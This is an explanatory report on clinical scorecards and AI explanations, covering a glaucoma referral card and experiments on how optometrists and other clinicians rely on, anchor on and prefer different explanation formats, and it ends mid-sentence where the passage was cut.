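Mamidi and colleagues built their card from the records of 7,262 patients in Alabama, 912 of whom had COVID-19. Their example questionnaire has 22 yes-or-no questions and a base score of 320. A cough adds 36 points, and no cough deducts 44. Totals from 450 to 696 count as high risk.

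By default, scorecardpy gives higher totals to people at lower risk, and 600 points means a 5% chance of infection. On this card, 600 is well inside the high-risk range, so the researchers must have reversed the sign or told the software to treat a negative test as the event. A reader who assumed the defaults would get the risks backwards.

The researchers also weighted the records so that the infected patients had the same total weight as the 6,350 others. This makes the model's odds of infection about seven times too high for the patients they studied. With this weighting, the base score on the default scale should be about 388, but they print 320. The check on the glaucoma card could be that far off too.

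The high-risk boundary is also hard to justify. Someone who answers no to every question scores 230, while someone with a cough, a fever, an upper respiratory infection, pneumonia and respiratory failure scores 414, which is still below the high-risk range. Mamidi and colleagues call the questionnaire an example, not a diagnostic tool, and they wanted the model to miss few infections.

### Results on the test set

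Gomez and colleagues tested the glaucoma card on patients they had held back, alongside a neural network that also uses images of the visual field and nerve-fibre results. The card put 71% of the eyes in the right category and the network 77%. The table gives each model's precision and its recall, which is the share of eyes in a category that the model found:

| Category | Recall, card | Recall, network | Precision, card | Precision, network |
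|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery within 3 months | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Surgery in 3 to 12 months | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| No surgery within a year | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The card correctly marked twice as many urgent eyes as the network, despite its lower accuracy. The recall and accuracy figures imply that, of every 1,000 eyes in the test set, about 750 had no surgery within a year, 175 had it within 3 months and 75 had it later in the year. So the card correctly marked about 121 urgent eyes and the network about 61. The card also recommended a referral for about 180 eyes that had no surgery, compared with 60 for the network. Because eyes without surgery are common, these extra referrals lowered the card's accuracy more than the extra urgent cases raised it.

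A rule that never referred anyone would have been right for about 75% of the eyes. That is more accurate than the card and almost as accurate as the network, but the rule would have missed every urgent case.

The card is weakest in its middle band. About 155 of every 1,000 eyes fall into this band, and only about 19 of those had surgery in 3 to 12 months. That is a precision of 0.12, not much better than the roughly 0.075 expected from choosing eyes at random.

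One reason is that the card's total measures how likely surgery is, but the researchers translated it into how soon surgery will happen. A total of 450 may only reflect the model's uncertainty about whether the eye needs an operation. If it does need one, the need could be immediate.

Eyes that had surgery later did fall between the other two groups on average. In the Wilmer data, the median eye pressure was 22 millimetres of mercury for eyes that had surgery within 3 months, 19 for those that had it later in the year, and 16 or 17 for the rest. But the groups overlapped heavily. Half of the eyes in the first group had pressures between 14 and 30, as did most of the eyes in the other two.

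The researchers could have raised the card's accuracy by moving the whole yellow band to green. At least 80 of the roughly 155 eyes in the band had no surgery, so the change would lose 19 correct answers and gain 80 or more. But the band probably also contains some urgent eyes, and those patients would then get no appointment.

### Choosing the cut-offs

Gomez and colleagues chose the cut-offs that gave the highest accuracy on their validation data. Accuracy gives every error the same weight, but an unnecessary urgent appointment takes up some of the patient's time and a place in the clinic, while a missed urgent case may lead to permanent sight loss.

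A better cut-off takes the two harms into account. Suppose that a missed urgent case does harm M and a needless urgent referral does harm N, and that the patient's probability of being an urgent case is p. Without a referral, the expected harm is p × M. With one, it is (1 − p) × N. Referring is better when

p × M > (1 − p) × N

which is the same as p / (1 − p) > N / M, or p > N / (N + M). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless referral, it is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The last column gives the matching totals on the glaucoma card, if it uses the scorecardpy defaults:

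| Harm of a missed case, in needless referrals | Refer if the risk is above | Refer if the total is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 388 |
| 2 | 33% | 438 |
| 4 | 20% | 488 |
| 9 | 10% | 546 |
| 19 | 5% | 600 |

Each doubling of the harm ratio raises the cut-off by 50 points, the number of points that doubles the odds. The cut-off in the first row is close to the card's actual red boundary of 395, as one would expect if the cut-offs were chosen for accuracy. This is slight further evidence for the default scale. Using 395 amounts to counting a missed urgent case as only 1.1 times as bad as a needless urgent referral.

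Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that such thresholds should be chosen on medical grounds, not by searching for the best statistical score. Their example is a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between an advanced and a conservative operation. Doctors often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. After consulting clinicians in different countries, the developers considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable.

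Nobody has published a comparable ratio for glaucoma referrals by optometrists, as far as the literature on this card goes. Nine to one is only an illustration, but it changes the comparison between the card and the network a great deal. The table applies it to 1,000 test eyes and counts as missed any urgent eye outside the red band:

| Rule | Urgent eyes missed | Needless urgent referrals | Total harm, ratio 1 to 1 | Total harm, ratio 9 to 1 |
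|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | 54 | 95 | 149 | 581 |
| Network | 114 | 57 | 171 | 1,083 |
| Refer nobody urgently | 175 | 0 | 175 | 1,575 |
| Refer everybody urgently | 0 | 825 | 825 | 825 |

At nine to one, the network with its published cut-offs does worse than sending everyone to a specialist urgently. The card does better than both, and a cut-off above 395 might improve it further. The table somewhat understates how well both models do, because some of the missed eyes were in the yellow band and would still have been referred, though later.

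A cut-off of 546 would turn the whole yellow band red, along with part of the green band. Most clinics couldn't see that many people within 3 months, and each needless urgent visit would delay somebody else's. This raises the harm of a needless referral and lowers the cut-off. Limited capacity also justifies the yellow band, because an appointment in eight months takes up less scarce capacity than one next week and so is worth offering at a lower risk. On the default scale, the boundary at 500 implies that missing a case is nearly five times as bad as a needless referral. That may be about right for a non-urgent visit, but it would be better if the researchers had chosen the ratio deliberately.

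A threshold based on harms also needs calibrated risks, but Gomez and colleagues report no calibration for the card. In the group's earlier work, the 3-month network's average prediction was 0.4, although only 27% of the eyes in that data had surgery. The researchers set its cut-off at 0.6, the value that maximised the Youden index, which is sensitivity (also called recall) plus specificity (the share of people without the event whom the model clears) minus 1. Van Calster and colleagues point out that the best cut-off by this index should equal the share of people with the event, here 27%. The network therefore seems to overstate the risks, and applying a 10% threshold to its output would refer too many people. Wang, Bradley and colleagues do say that clinics could adjust the cut-off to their own preferences.

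Accuracy can also mislead because, at thresholds other than 50%, a model with wrong probabilities can score higher than one with the true probabilities, as Van Calster and colleagues show. The F10 score led to the opposite error in the urinary infection card, which flagged most patients.

### What doctors do with a band

Emergency doctors have used a card with risk bands for chest pain since 2008. The HEART score has five items, each scored from 0 to 2: the patient's history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. *HEART Score Agreement Between Attending and Resident Emergency Medicine Physicians* explains that a total of 3 or less puts a patient in the low-risk band, and doctors can usually send these patients home.

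Wang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin (HEART)*, examined 33,392 patients in the low-risk band at six Texas emergency departments. The doctors entered the scores themselves before deciding what to do, and no rule forced them to follow the result. They sent 93.7% of the patients home and admitted the rest. This agreement doesn't prove that the band influenced the doctors, because they would have sent many of these patients home without a card.

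The exceptions are more informative. Some patients had a worrying result on one item but few points on the others, and the doctors often acted on that item. The published counts for troponin give these admission rates within the low-risk band:

| Troponin item | Patients | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points (normal) | 33,181 | 6% |
| 1 point (up to three times the normal limit) | 190 | 54% |
| 2 points (three times the limit or more) | 21 | 90% |

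A patient with 2 points for troponin and 1 for age has the same total of 3 as a patient with 1 point each for history, age and risk factors. The card gives both the same recommendation, but doctors treated them differently. They also used information that the card lacks, admitting 102 of the 135 patients whose troponin rose or fell between tests.

Local habits also affected admissions. After the researchers adjusted for patients' characteristics, the odds of admission at one hospital were a fifth of those at another. *Clinical Care Delivery in Chest Pain Patients Without an Acute Coronary Syndrome* found much weaker compliance elsewhere. Doctors there recorded a HEART score for only 24.6% of patients, and 35.8%, presumably of those with a score, were admitted despite a low-risk result.

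The Texas doctors' exceptions seem to have been sensible. Within 30 days, 1.90% of the admitted patients had died, had a heart attack or had a procedure to reopen or bypass a heart artery, compared with 0.26% of those sent home. But 29 of the 40 events among the admitted patients were procedures, and a hospital stay makes doctors more likely to find and treat a narrowed artery. Heart attacks were equally rare in both groups. Deaths were about eight times as common among admitted patients, who also had more kidney disease and heart failure, so the doctors probably recognised some sicker people. Two thirds of all the events still happened to patients they had sent home.

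Grouping totals into bands also loses information. *Elevated Major Adverse Cardiac Event (MACE) Risk* reports that 4.4% of patients with a HEART score of exactly 3 had a serious heart event within 90 days, while none of those with 0 to 2 points did. The study covered a single hospital, but it cites others with rates near or above 3% at this score. Many emergency doctors accept a risk of up to 2% when they send a patient home. By the formula above, a 2% threshold treats a missed event as being as bad as 49 needless admissions. With that threshold, the low-risk band should end at 2 points.

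*Diagnostic Decision-Making Variability Between Novice and Expert Optometrists for Glaucoma* reports that optometrists differ in how soon they would want to see the same patient again, so bands in months may be more useful to them than a bare risk. The emergency doctors' behaviour is a reason to show the points for each item as well as the band. On the glaucoma card, a patient who loses 55 points on one item and gains 90 on the others has a total of 505, which is green. An optometrist who saw only the band would have no reason to look again at the item on which the patient lost 55 points.

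## Testing the glaucoma card on 87 optometrists

Gomez and colleagues tried the card on 87 optometrists. Each of them judged 20 patients from their clinical details, visual field test and nerve-fibre scan, and chose among the card's three recommendations. They judged five patients in each of four conditions:

| Condition | Shown beside the patient's data |
|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing |
| Recommendation only | The AI's choice among the three options |
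| Feature list | The AI's choice and the names of the three features with the largest SHAP contributions |
| Scorecard | The AI's choice, the points for each item and the sum that gives the total |

The correct answer again depended on the timing of surgery. In every condition with AI, the recommendation was right for four of the five patients, so an optometrist who accepted all the advice would have scored 80%.

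The researchers picked patients for whom the neural network and the card gave the same answer. The advice was therefore equally good in each AI condition, and any difference between the conditions should come from the presentation. But this choice also excluded every patient for whom it matters which model a clinic uses, so the experiment could not measure the benefit of the extra urgent eyes the card had found on the test set.

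The feature list was a weak version of SHAP because it gave three feature names without the bars that normally show the size of each contribution. The optometrists could learn that eye pressure had mattered, but not how much. The experiment is a fair test of a short list of names against a full points table, but it provides little evidence about how the card compares with an ordinary SHAP chart.

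### Accuracy

| Condition | Correct referrals | Agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51% | – |
| Recommendation only | 58% | 72% |
| Feature list | 60% | 78% |
| Scorecard | 62% | 79% |

The optometrists did better with AI than without it, but Gomez and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy among the three AI conditions. The experiment was too small to show whether the card adds anything. Each condition had 87 × 5 = 435 decisions, so the card's 4-point lead over the bare recommendation was about 17 decisions. If the decisions were independent, the margin of error on that difference would be about 6.5 points either way, so the card could slightly lower accuracy or raise it by ten points. The researchers would have needed roughly 2,350 decisions per condition, more than five times as many, for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 4 points.

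The advantage of AI over no AI is larger, but some of it may come from practice, because the condition without AI always came first. The optometrists had already judged five patients before they saw a recommendation, so they were used to the format and the three options. Fatigue could have had the opposite effect. Researchers usually vary the order to deal with this. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did so in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, where 22 general practitioners went through eight blocks of lung cases in different orders.

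Gomez and colleagues also measured needless urgency, the rate at which optometrists referred patients sooner than necessary. It was 0.49 without AI and 0.38 with the card, the same as the overall error rates in those conditions. If these figures were shares of all decisions, no optometrist would ever have referred a patient too late, so they are probably shares of the patients who had no urgent need. Fewer needless urgent appointments would help a crowded clinic, but the order of the conditions could explain some of the drop, as with the gain in accuracy, because the optometrists worked without AI first. The drop also has to be weighed against missed urgent cases, which do far more harm.

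### Two titles for one experiment

The title of the 2024 preprint begins *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals* and ends with the caveat that optometrists working with the AI still did worse than the AI by itself. The journal version has a more cautious title, *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI*. In its abstract, Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2025) report nearly the same comparison for the same 87 optometrists, who were 60% accurate with AI and 51% accurate without it, while the AI alone was 80% accurate. But they conclude that explanations "did not enhance performance" and left the optometrists uncertain about when to trust the AI.

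The 60% is an average of the three AI conditions, one of which had no explanation. Most of the improvement came from the recommendation alone, which accounts for 7 of the 11 points between no AI and the card. The preprint's title can easily make readers think the explanations produced the improvement.

The journal abstract is closer to the evidence but goes slightly too far in the other direction. A real difference may not reach significance with 435 decisions per condition, and accuracy rose slightly with each fuller explanation. The data support the weaker claim that nobody has shown a benefit from the explanations. A clinic that chose the card because of this experiment would be relying on 17 decisions.

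### Following wrong advice

Over-reliance means following a recommendation when it is wrong. Each optometrist saw one wrong recommendation in each AI condition, so the published rates of 0.77, 0.92 and 0.85 correspond to 67, 80 and 74 of the 87 optometrists. Together with the agreement rates, these counts also show how often the optometrists followed the AI when it was right:

| Condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
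|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 71% | 77% |
| Feature list | 75% | 92% |
| Scorecard | 77% | 85% |

With the feature list, 13 more optometrists followed the wrong advice than with the bare recommendation. That difference of 15 percentage points has a margin of error of about 10, so it is probably not due to chance. For the card, the difference is 8 percentage points with a margin of about 12, so it is unclear whether the card had any effect. The journal abstract likewise attributes the rise in over-reliance only to the post-hoc explanations.

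Each condition had only one patient with wrong advice, so the choice of patient could also have affected the results. If that patient in the feature-list condition was an especially deceptive case, the over-reliance rate would be high whatever the optometrists saw beside the advice. Rotating the patients evenly among the conditions would remove this problem, but a handful of patients would still be weak evidence for a general claim about how explanations affect over-reliance.

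In all three conditions, the optometrists followed wrong advice more often than right advice. The way the researchers selected patients probably explains this. A neural network and a points table work differently, so when both give the same wrong answer, the patient's measurements probably point towards it. The patient might have had alarming eye pressure but never had surgery, or had mild results and an operation a month later. An optometrist reading those measurements without AI would tend to make the same mistake. Explaining the calculation can't help much with such a patient, because the calculation is reasonable given the misleading measurements.

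Few of the optometrists who rejected the wrong advice chose the right answer. When optometrists saw only the recommendation, 20 rejected it, and the published accuracy implies that about six of them chose correctly, give or take four because of rounding. The number was about two with the feature list and close to zero with the card. There were three options, so an optometrist could reject a wrong recommendation and still choose another wrong answer.

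With the card, the optometrists rejected 23% of the AI's right recommendations and so lost about 78 correct answers out of 435, or 18 percentage points. This accounts for the whole gap between their 62% and the 80% the AI scored alone, because they corrected almost none of the AI's mistakes. An optometrist who relied on the AI completely would have had the best score in the experiment, so the usual worry about over-reliance can be misleading here.

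Complete reliance would still not be good practice. The AI was right for 80% of these patients because the researchers selected them to produce that rate. The card was right for 71% of the test set, and nobody knows the figure for patients at an ordinary optometrist's practice. Some of the rejected advice may also have been medically poor, since the right answer depends on what surgeons at one hospital decided to do.

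An explanation that merely persuades people will raise accuracy whenever the AI is usually right. Suppose it leads an optometrist to accept five more recommendations in every hundred, regardless of their quality. If the AI is right 80% of the time, four of those five will be right. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether an explanation helps people judge the advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern with written explanations. They raised the share of good decisions by 2 to 4 percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with an explanation and 40.0% without one.

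### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Tversky and Kahneman described it in 1974 after finding that even an irrelevant number pulled people's later estimates towards it. An AI's recommendation can act as the anchor for a doctor, who may examine the patient's results carefully and still end up closer to the AI's answer than she would have without it.

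Psychologists often measure the effect of advice on numerical judgements with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 30% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, then sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 40%. The weight she gave the AI's advice is (40 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it. A weight of 0.5 need not be a mistake, because the average of two independent estimates is generally better than either. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which people typically moved only about 30% of the way towards advice. In one study, family doctors who estimated cancer risks with AI gave its advice a weight of about 0.54.

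Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, the experts had a time limit for half of the images. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and more so under time pressure. Experienced pathologists relied on it less. In about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing inaccurate advice.

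That 7% is not directly comparable with the 77% to 92% in the glaucoma experiment. Rosbach and colleagues counted only cases in which advice overturned a correct judgement. The glaucoma figures are percentages of the wrong recommendations only, and they count every answer that matched the AI's, whether or not the AI had changed the optometrist's mind. The optometrists' answers matched wrong advice in 15% to 18% of all decisions. It is impossible to tell how many of them would have chosen the same answer unaided, because they judged different patients with and without AI.

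The same gap weakens the journal article's claim about anchoring. Gomez and colleagues base the claim on agreement with the AI, which rose from 72% with the bare recommendation to 78% and 79% with the two kinds of explanation. A designer would want agreement to rise when the advice is right. Anchoring would produce that increase, but so would explanations that convinced the optometrists on their merits. Separating the two causes would require the optometrists to judge each patient before and after seeing the advice.

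Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used a design of this kind with 27 people who solved visual puzzles. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer after each step. Their accuracy was 37% alone, 50% after the AI's answer and 49% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale when they saw the explanation, even though their accuracy did not improve. The same three steps would suit the glaucoma card well, though the puzzles are far from medicine.

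### Why a clear calculation can hide a wrong answer

The case for a scorecard depends on people noticing when a model goes wrong if they can see how it works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* with a model much like a scorecard. In four experiments, about 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. Some saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its prediction. The predictions were the same for both groups, and the model used either two features or eight.

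People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were much better at guessing what it would predict, so they had understood it. On ordinary apartments, they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model as a black box. The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added the full price for each bathroom and greatly overestimated the apartment's price. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than those who could not, even though the coefficients showed where it came from.

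Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. People may also have anchored on a high price, because in the first two experiments they had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate, and those who understood the model guessed high. Two further experiments fit this account. When people estimated all the prices before learning about the model, those who saw the coefficients were as good as the others at correcting the mistake. The same happened when a red message warned them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

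The participants were members of the public with no special knowledge of property, and they had little at stake. Optometrists know which eye measurements look odd, so they may be harder to distract. But the remedies would be easy to try on the glaucoma card. The software could ask for the optometrist's own referral decision before it showed a total, and it could flag any measurement outside the range that the card's developers had seen. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding the model's workings until the user asks for them, but the usual reason for having a scorecard is that its workings are visible.

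*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) offers a more general reason why visible calculations often fail to help. It argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets the person check the answer, and that how faithfully it describes the model's reasoning hardly matters. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way out. If it highlights the path, anyone can check whether it reaches the exit. If it lists the features of the maze that influenced its answer, the person still has to solve the maze or trust the answer.

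The paper sorts 29 earlier experiments by this criterion. In five, the explanation allowed people to check the answer, and the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 others, the explanation did not allow a check, and the pair did no better than the better of the two alone. The last three had mixed results, because people did as well when given only the AI's answer and its confidence. The match is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, because the person who judged whether each explanation allowed a check could already see how the experiment had turned out.

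An optometrist can check the sum behind the example patient's total of 342 on the glaucoma card in a few seconds, but that can't confirm whether the patient will need surgery within 3 months. Suppose the patient's largest deduction, 55 points, came from a visual field test that went badly because the patient was tired. The points would be correct for the recorded result and would add up correctly, but the referral would be needlessly urgent. The optometrist would have to doubt the test result to catch the mistake.

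The card helps somewhat with that. It shows that the urgent referral rests on that one result, so repeating the test would be worthwhile. A list of three feature names without magnitudes could not show this. Fok treats the chance to check an answer as a matter of degree, and the card probably gives optometrists a slightly better chance than the list does. But in the experiment, 74 of the 87 optometrists still followed the wrong advice when they had the card, and almost none of the rest found the right answer.

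Explanations help more when readers can check them against something they can see for themselves. Cohen and colleagues found that written explanations raised accuracy on logic questions from 48.5% to 72.5%, presumably because a reader can test each step of an argument. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that 101 radiologists were 7 percentage points more accurate with step-by-step reasoning than with a diagnosis that came with little or no explanation. The radiologists could check the scans for the signs that the reasoning described.

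### What the optometrists preferred

When Gomez and colleagues asked the optometrists which form of advice they liked best, 54% chose the scorecard and 31% the feature list. They also rated the scorecard more useful and more promising, and believed they had taken its advice into account more. Their trust in the AI and their confidence in their own decisions did not differ between the conditions.

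The optometrists' belief about taking advice into account was only partly accurate, since they agreed with the AI in 79% of decisions with the card and 78% with the feature list. They may also have preferred the card because a table of points with a coloured band is a more finished product than three words. A proper SHAP chart might have attracted more votes than the list did.

The most popular format in this experiment also had the highest accuracy, but the preference was much clearer than the small gain in accuracy. Other studies have found that preference and performance can conflict. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave answers that were right 75% of the time, and explained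 each one with either a list of the ingredients it had recognised or four photographs of meals it had classed as similar.

People preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more, but they caught more of the AI's mistakes with the photographs. In one example, the AI mistook churros with chocolate sauce for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, an error anyone could see by comparing the pictures. People may have accepted the ingredient lists more readily because they were easier to read.

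The preferences also depended on the task. In a separate experiment, Buçinca and colleagues asked people to predict the AI's answer instead of judging the food themselves, and this time people trusted and preferred the photographs. Researchers often use these prediction tasks to test whether an explanation is clear, but the tasks make people study the AI closely, which a busy optometrist may not do. A glaucoma card could easily pass such a test without improving referrals, because people can predict its recommendation by adding up the points.

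The general practitioners in the study by Chu and colleagues trusted highlighted text most and gave it the most votes, but the format had no significant effect on their diagnoses. Their accuracy was already above 95%, which left little room for any format to improve it.

Preferences still matter to a clinic because doctors may stop using a tool they dislike. The optometrists liked the card, which is a reason to expect that they would use it. To learn whether it improves their referrals, researchers would need to test many more than one wrong recommendation per condition, including some on which the card and the network disagree.

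## Charts, text and clinical notes tested as explanations

In the glaucoma experiment, clinicians saw a points table and the researchers scored their decisions against a correct answer. Most experiments on explanations in medicine use other formats, and many don't score decisions. How much we can learn from them about scorecards depends on what the researchers measured.

### What researchers usually measure

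Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 82 studies in which people judged or used AI explanations. They left out experiments in which a person secretly played the part of the AI. Some of the things the studies measured were:

| Measure | Studies (of 82) |
|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 |
| Trust | 30 |
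| Performance against a correct answer | 23 |
| Users' confidence in their own decisions | 22 |
| Willingness to hand a decision to the AI | 2 |

Fewer than a third of the studies could show whether people made better decisions. The figure for understanding is too high, because 17 studies relied only on users' own opinions of how well they understood.

The last row uses a narrow definition of reliance, which leaves out ten other studies that measured how far people changed their answers after seeing the AI's output, or how often they agreed with it. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues counted these as tests of how convincing an explanation is, which seems right, since people can move towards a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

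Scorecards work with tables of measurements, and 35 of the studies used this kind of data. But of the studies that scored decisions, most used images and only five used tables.

The studies were also small, with 34.5 participants on average. Of the 41 that used only quantitative methods, 21 had 16 participants or fewer. If 16 people each judged five patients in each of two conditions, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy would be about ±15 percentage points. The glaucoma experiment had more than five times as many people, but a difference of 4 points was still inconclusive.

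### QCancer as a chart and as text

QCancer is a regression model that British general practitioners (GPs) can use to estimate a patient's risk of cancer. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier experiments with it. In the first, GPs saw QCancer's estimates for invented patients. They changed their inclination to refer 26% of the time, but reversed their decision only 3% of the time. The changed decisions were closer to clinical guidelines.

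In the second, the GPs also saw a chart of how much weight each of the patient's features had in the estimate, based on the regression coefficients. The chart did not increase their trust in QCancer or their use of its advice. The researchers suspected that the GPs had found the chart hard to understand, and Rago and colleagues set out to compare ways of explaining the same predictions.

One of their invented patients, Joyce Acorn, is 65 and smokes 20 cigarettes a day. She has indigestion, finds it hard to swallow and has lost her appetite. QCancer estimates her risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer (cancer of the stomach or gullet) at 31.9%. British guidelines set the referral threshold at 3%.

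The researchers explained this figure with two methods, SHAP and the simpler Occlusion-1, both of which compare Joyce with a healthy non-smoking woman of 40. Occlusion-1 changes one feature at a time to the healthy woman's value, keeps the others as they were, and records how much the risk changes. The first column of figures below shows its results, and the other two are calculated from them.

| Feature | Change in risk due to the feature (percentage points) | Risk without it | Points, if 10 points double the odds |
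|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | +30.8 | 1.1% | 54 |
| Age 65 instead of 40 | +28.7 | 3.2% | 38 |
| Indigestion | +22.1 | 9.8% | 21 |
| Heavy smoking | +17.7 | 14.2% | 15 |
| Loss of appetite | +11.3 | 20.6% | 9 |
| Body mass index 30.6 instead of 25 | −2.2 | 34.1% | −1 |

The changes in risk from Occlusion-1 add up to 108 percentage points, although Joyce's total risk is 31.9%. Most of her risk depends on several features occurring together, and Occlusion-1 counts that joint effect once for each feature. SHAP shares avoid this problem because they always add up to the difference between the patient's risk and the baseline.

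Points on a scorecard also add up, but on the log-odds scale. If QCancer's formula has no interactions between features, difficulty swallowing is worth the same 54 points for everyone. Those points raise Joyce's risk from 1.1% to 31.9%, and would raise the healthy 40-year-old woman's from about 0.004% to 0.16%. A chart of changes in probability shows how much the symptom matters for a particular patient, while a points table shows how strong the evidence is in general.

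Rago and colleagues presented the SHAP results as a bar chart and the Occlusion-1 results as either a bar chart or a list of short statements, such as "difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793%". A reader could easily think this means the symptom raised Joyce's risk by about a third, when it made the risk 29 times higher.

They recruited 99 members of the public online and 69 medical students at British universities. They dropped five members of the public who never managed to name the most important feature in an explanation, which left 94. Each person judged four patients, two with the SHAP chart and two with Occlusion-1. Half of the participants saw Occlusion-1 as a chart, and the other half saw it as text. They rated how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it, from 0 to 10. The table shows how much higher the ratings were than for the SHAP chart,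 with 95% intervals:

| Group | Format of Occlusion-1 | Understanding | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Chart | +0.04 (−0.37 to 0.45) | +0.39 (−0.03 to 0.80) |
| Public | Text | +0.80 (0.42 to 1.19) | +0.46 (0.12 to 0.81) |
| Students | Chart | +0.51 (−0.07 to 1.09) | +0.57 (0.04 to 1.10) |
| Students | Text | +0.67 (0.18 to 1.16) | +0.23 (−0.25 to 0.71) |

With chart and text combined, both groups felt they understood Occlusion-1, the simpler method, better than SHAP, and they trusted it more. But the Occlusion-1 chart had no significant advantage in understanding over the SHAP chart; only the Occlusion-1 text did. Rago and colleagues conclude that format is often more important than content.

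The public rated the text about one point above a chart of the same numbers, which fits this well. The students' ratings fit it less well. They rated the two Occlusion-1 formats about equally, and both above the SHAP chart by similar amounts, although one of these differences narrowly missed significance. They also trusted the Occlusion-1 chart significantly more than the SHAP chart, but did not trust the text significantly more than the SHAP chart. Their answers fit a preference for the simpler content at least as well.

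The text condition differed from the SHAP chart in both method and format, so the design can't fully separate their effects. Nobody saw SHAP as text, because the researchers thought its averages over combinations of features were too complicated to put into sentences without distorting them.

### Feeling of understanding and actual understanding

The researchers also tested whether people knew what the percentages meant. After each explanation, participants picked the correct description from four options, so a guess would be right 25% of the time. The published odds correspond to these success rates for a typical participant:

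| Group | SHAP | Occlusion-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 32% | 24% |
| Students | 24% | 39% |

Only the students' 39% was reliably better than guessing, yet the average ratings for understanding were between 5.5 and 6.8 out of 10. Most people could find the longest bar on a chart but didn't know what its length measured. Among the public, 72% correctly named the most important feature for at least three of the four patients, as did 86% of the students.

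The test may have been too strict about SHAP. It counted "the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature" as a wrong answer, but that is close to correct, because SHAP divides up the difference between the patient's risk and the baseline. The same answer is clearly wrong for Occlusion-1, as Joyce's total of 108 shows, so a participant who chose it for both methods would have badly misunderstood only Occlusion-1.

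### Clinical explanations for surgeons

Doctors may prefer an explanation that uses their own vocabulary. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), published in npj Digital Medicine, tested this with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions before and after receiving advice from an AI system, which gave its result alone, with SHAP, or with a clinical explanation. Each format had six written cases, and the design was counterbalanced to even out order effects.

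The clinicians accepted the advice more when it came with a clinical explanation than with either of the other formats. Trust, satisfaction and usability ratings all correlated with acceptance. The study's abstract doesn't include the sizes of these differences, so a hospital can't tell from it whether the gain would be noticeable in practice.

Higher acceptance is an improvement only if the recommendations are better than what the clinicians would have ordered unaided, and acceptance alone can't show that.

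The 2026 review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* consistently found that clinicians who trust a system more tend to accept its advice more. But it also found that clinicians often could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, and that their performance fell substantially when the AI was wrong.

Clinicians may find an explanation persuasive because it matches what they already believe. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews with heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff. Most liked SHAP charts, and many said the charts matched their clinical experience. One expected a particular blood marker to be the most relevant and was pleased to see it at the top. Another admitted, "I don't know what a SHAP value is", but most found the charts intuitive after a short explanation. Such agreement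 is reassuring, but it would not have helped the optometrists with patients whose measurements misled both them and the AI.

### Displays and alerts in intensive care

Two studies from 2026 looked at intensive care, where risks can change within hours. Xian, Mehandjiev and colleagues built a model that uses ten measurements from the previous six hours to predict whether a patient will need mechanical intubation (a breathing tube and ventilator) within the next hour. According to the trade article *Explainable AI Visualisations for ICU Intubation Risk*, they displayed the model's SHAP values in three ways. A force plot shows which features raise or lower the predicted risk, a bar chart shows how important each feature is over time, and a heatmap combines the patient's actual values with their contributions to the risk.

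The researchers surveyed 206 clinicians online and asked multiple-choice questions to check their comprehension:

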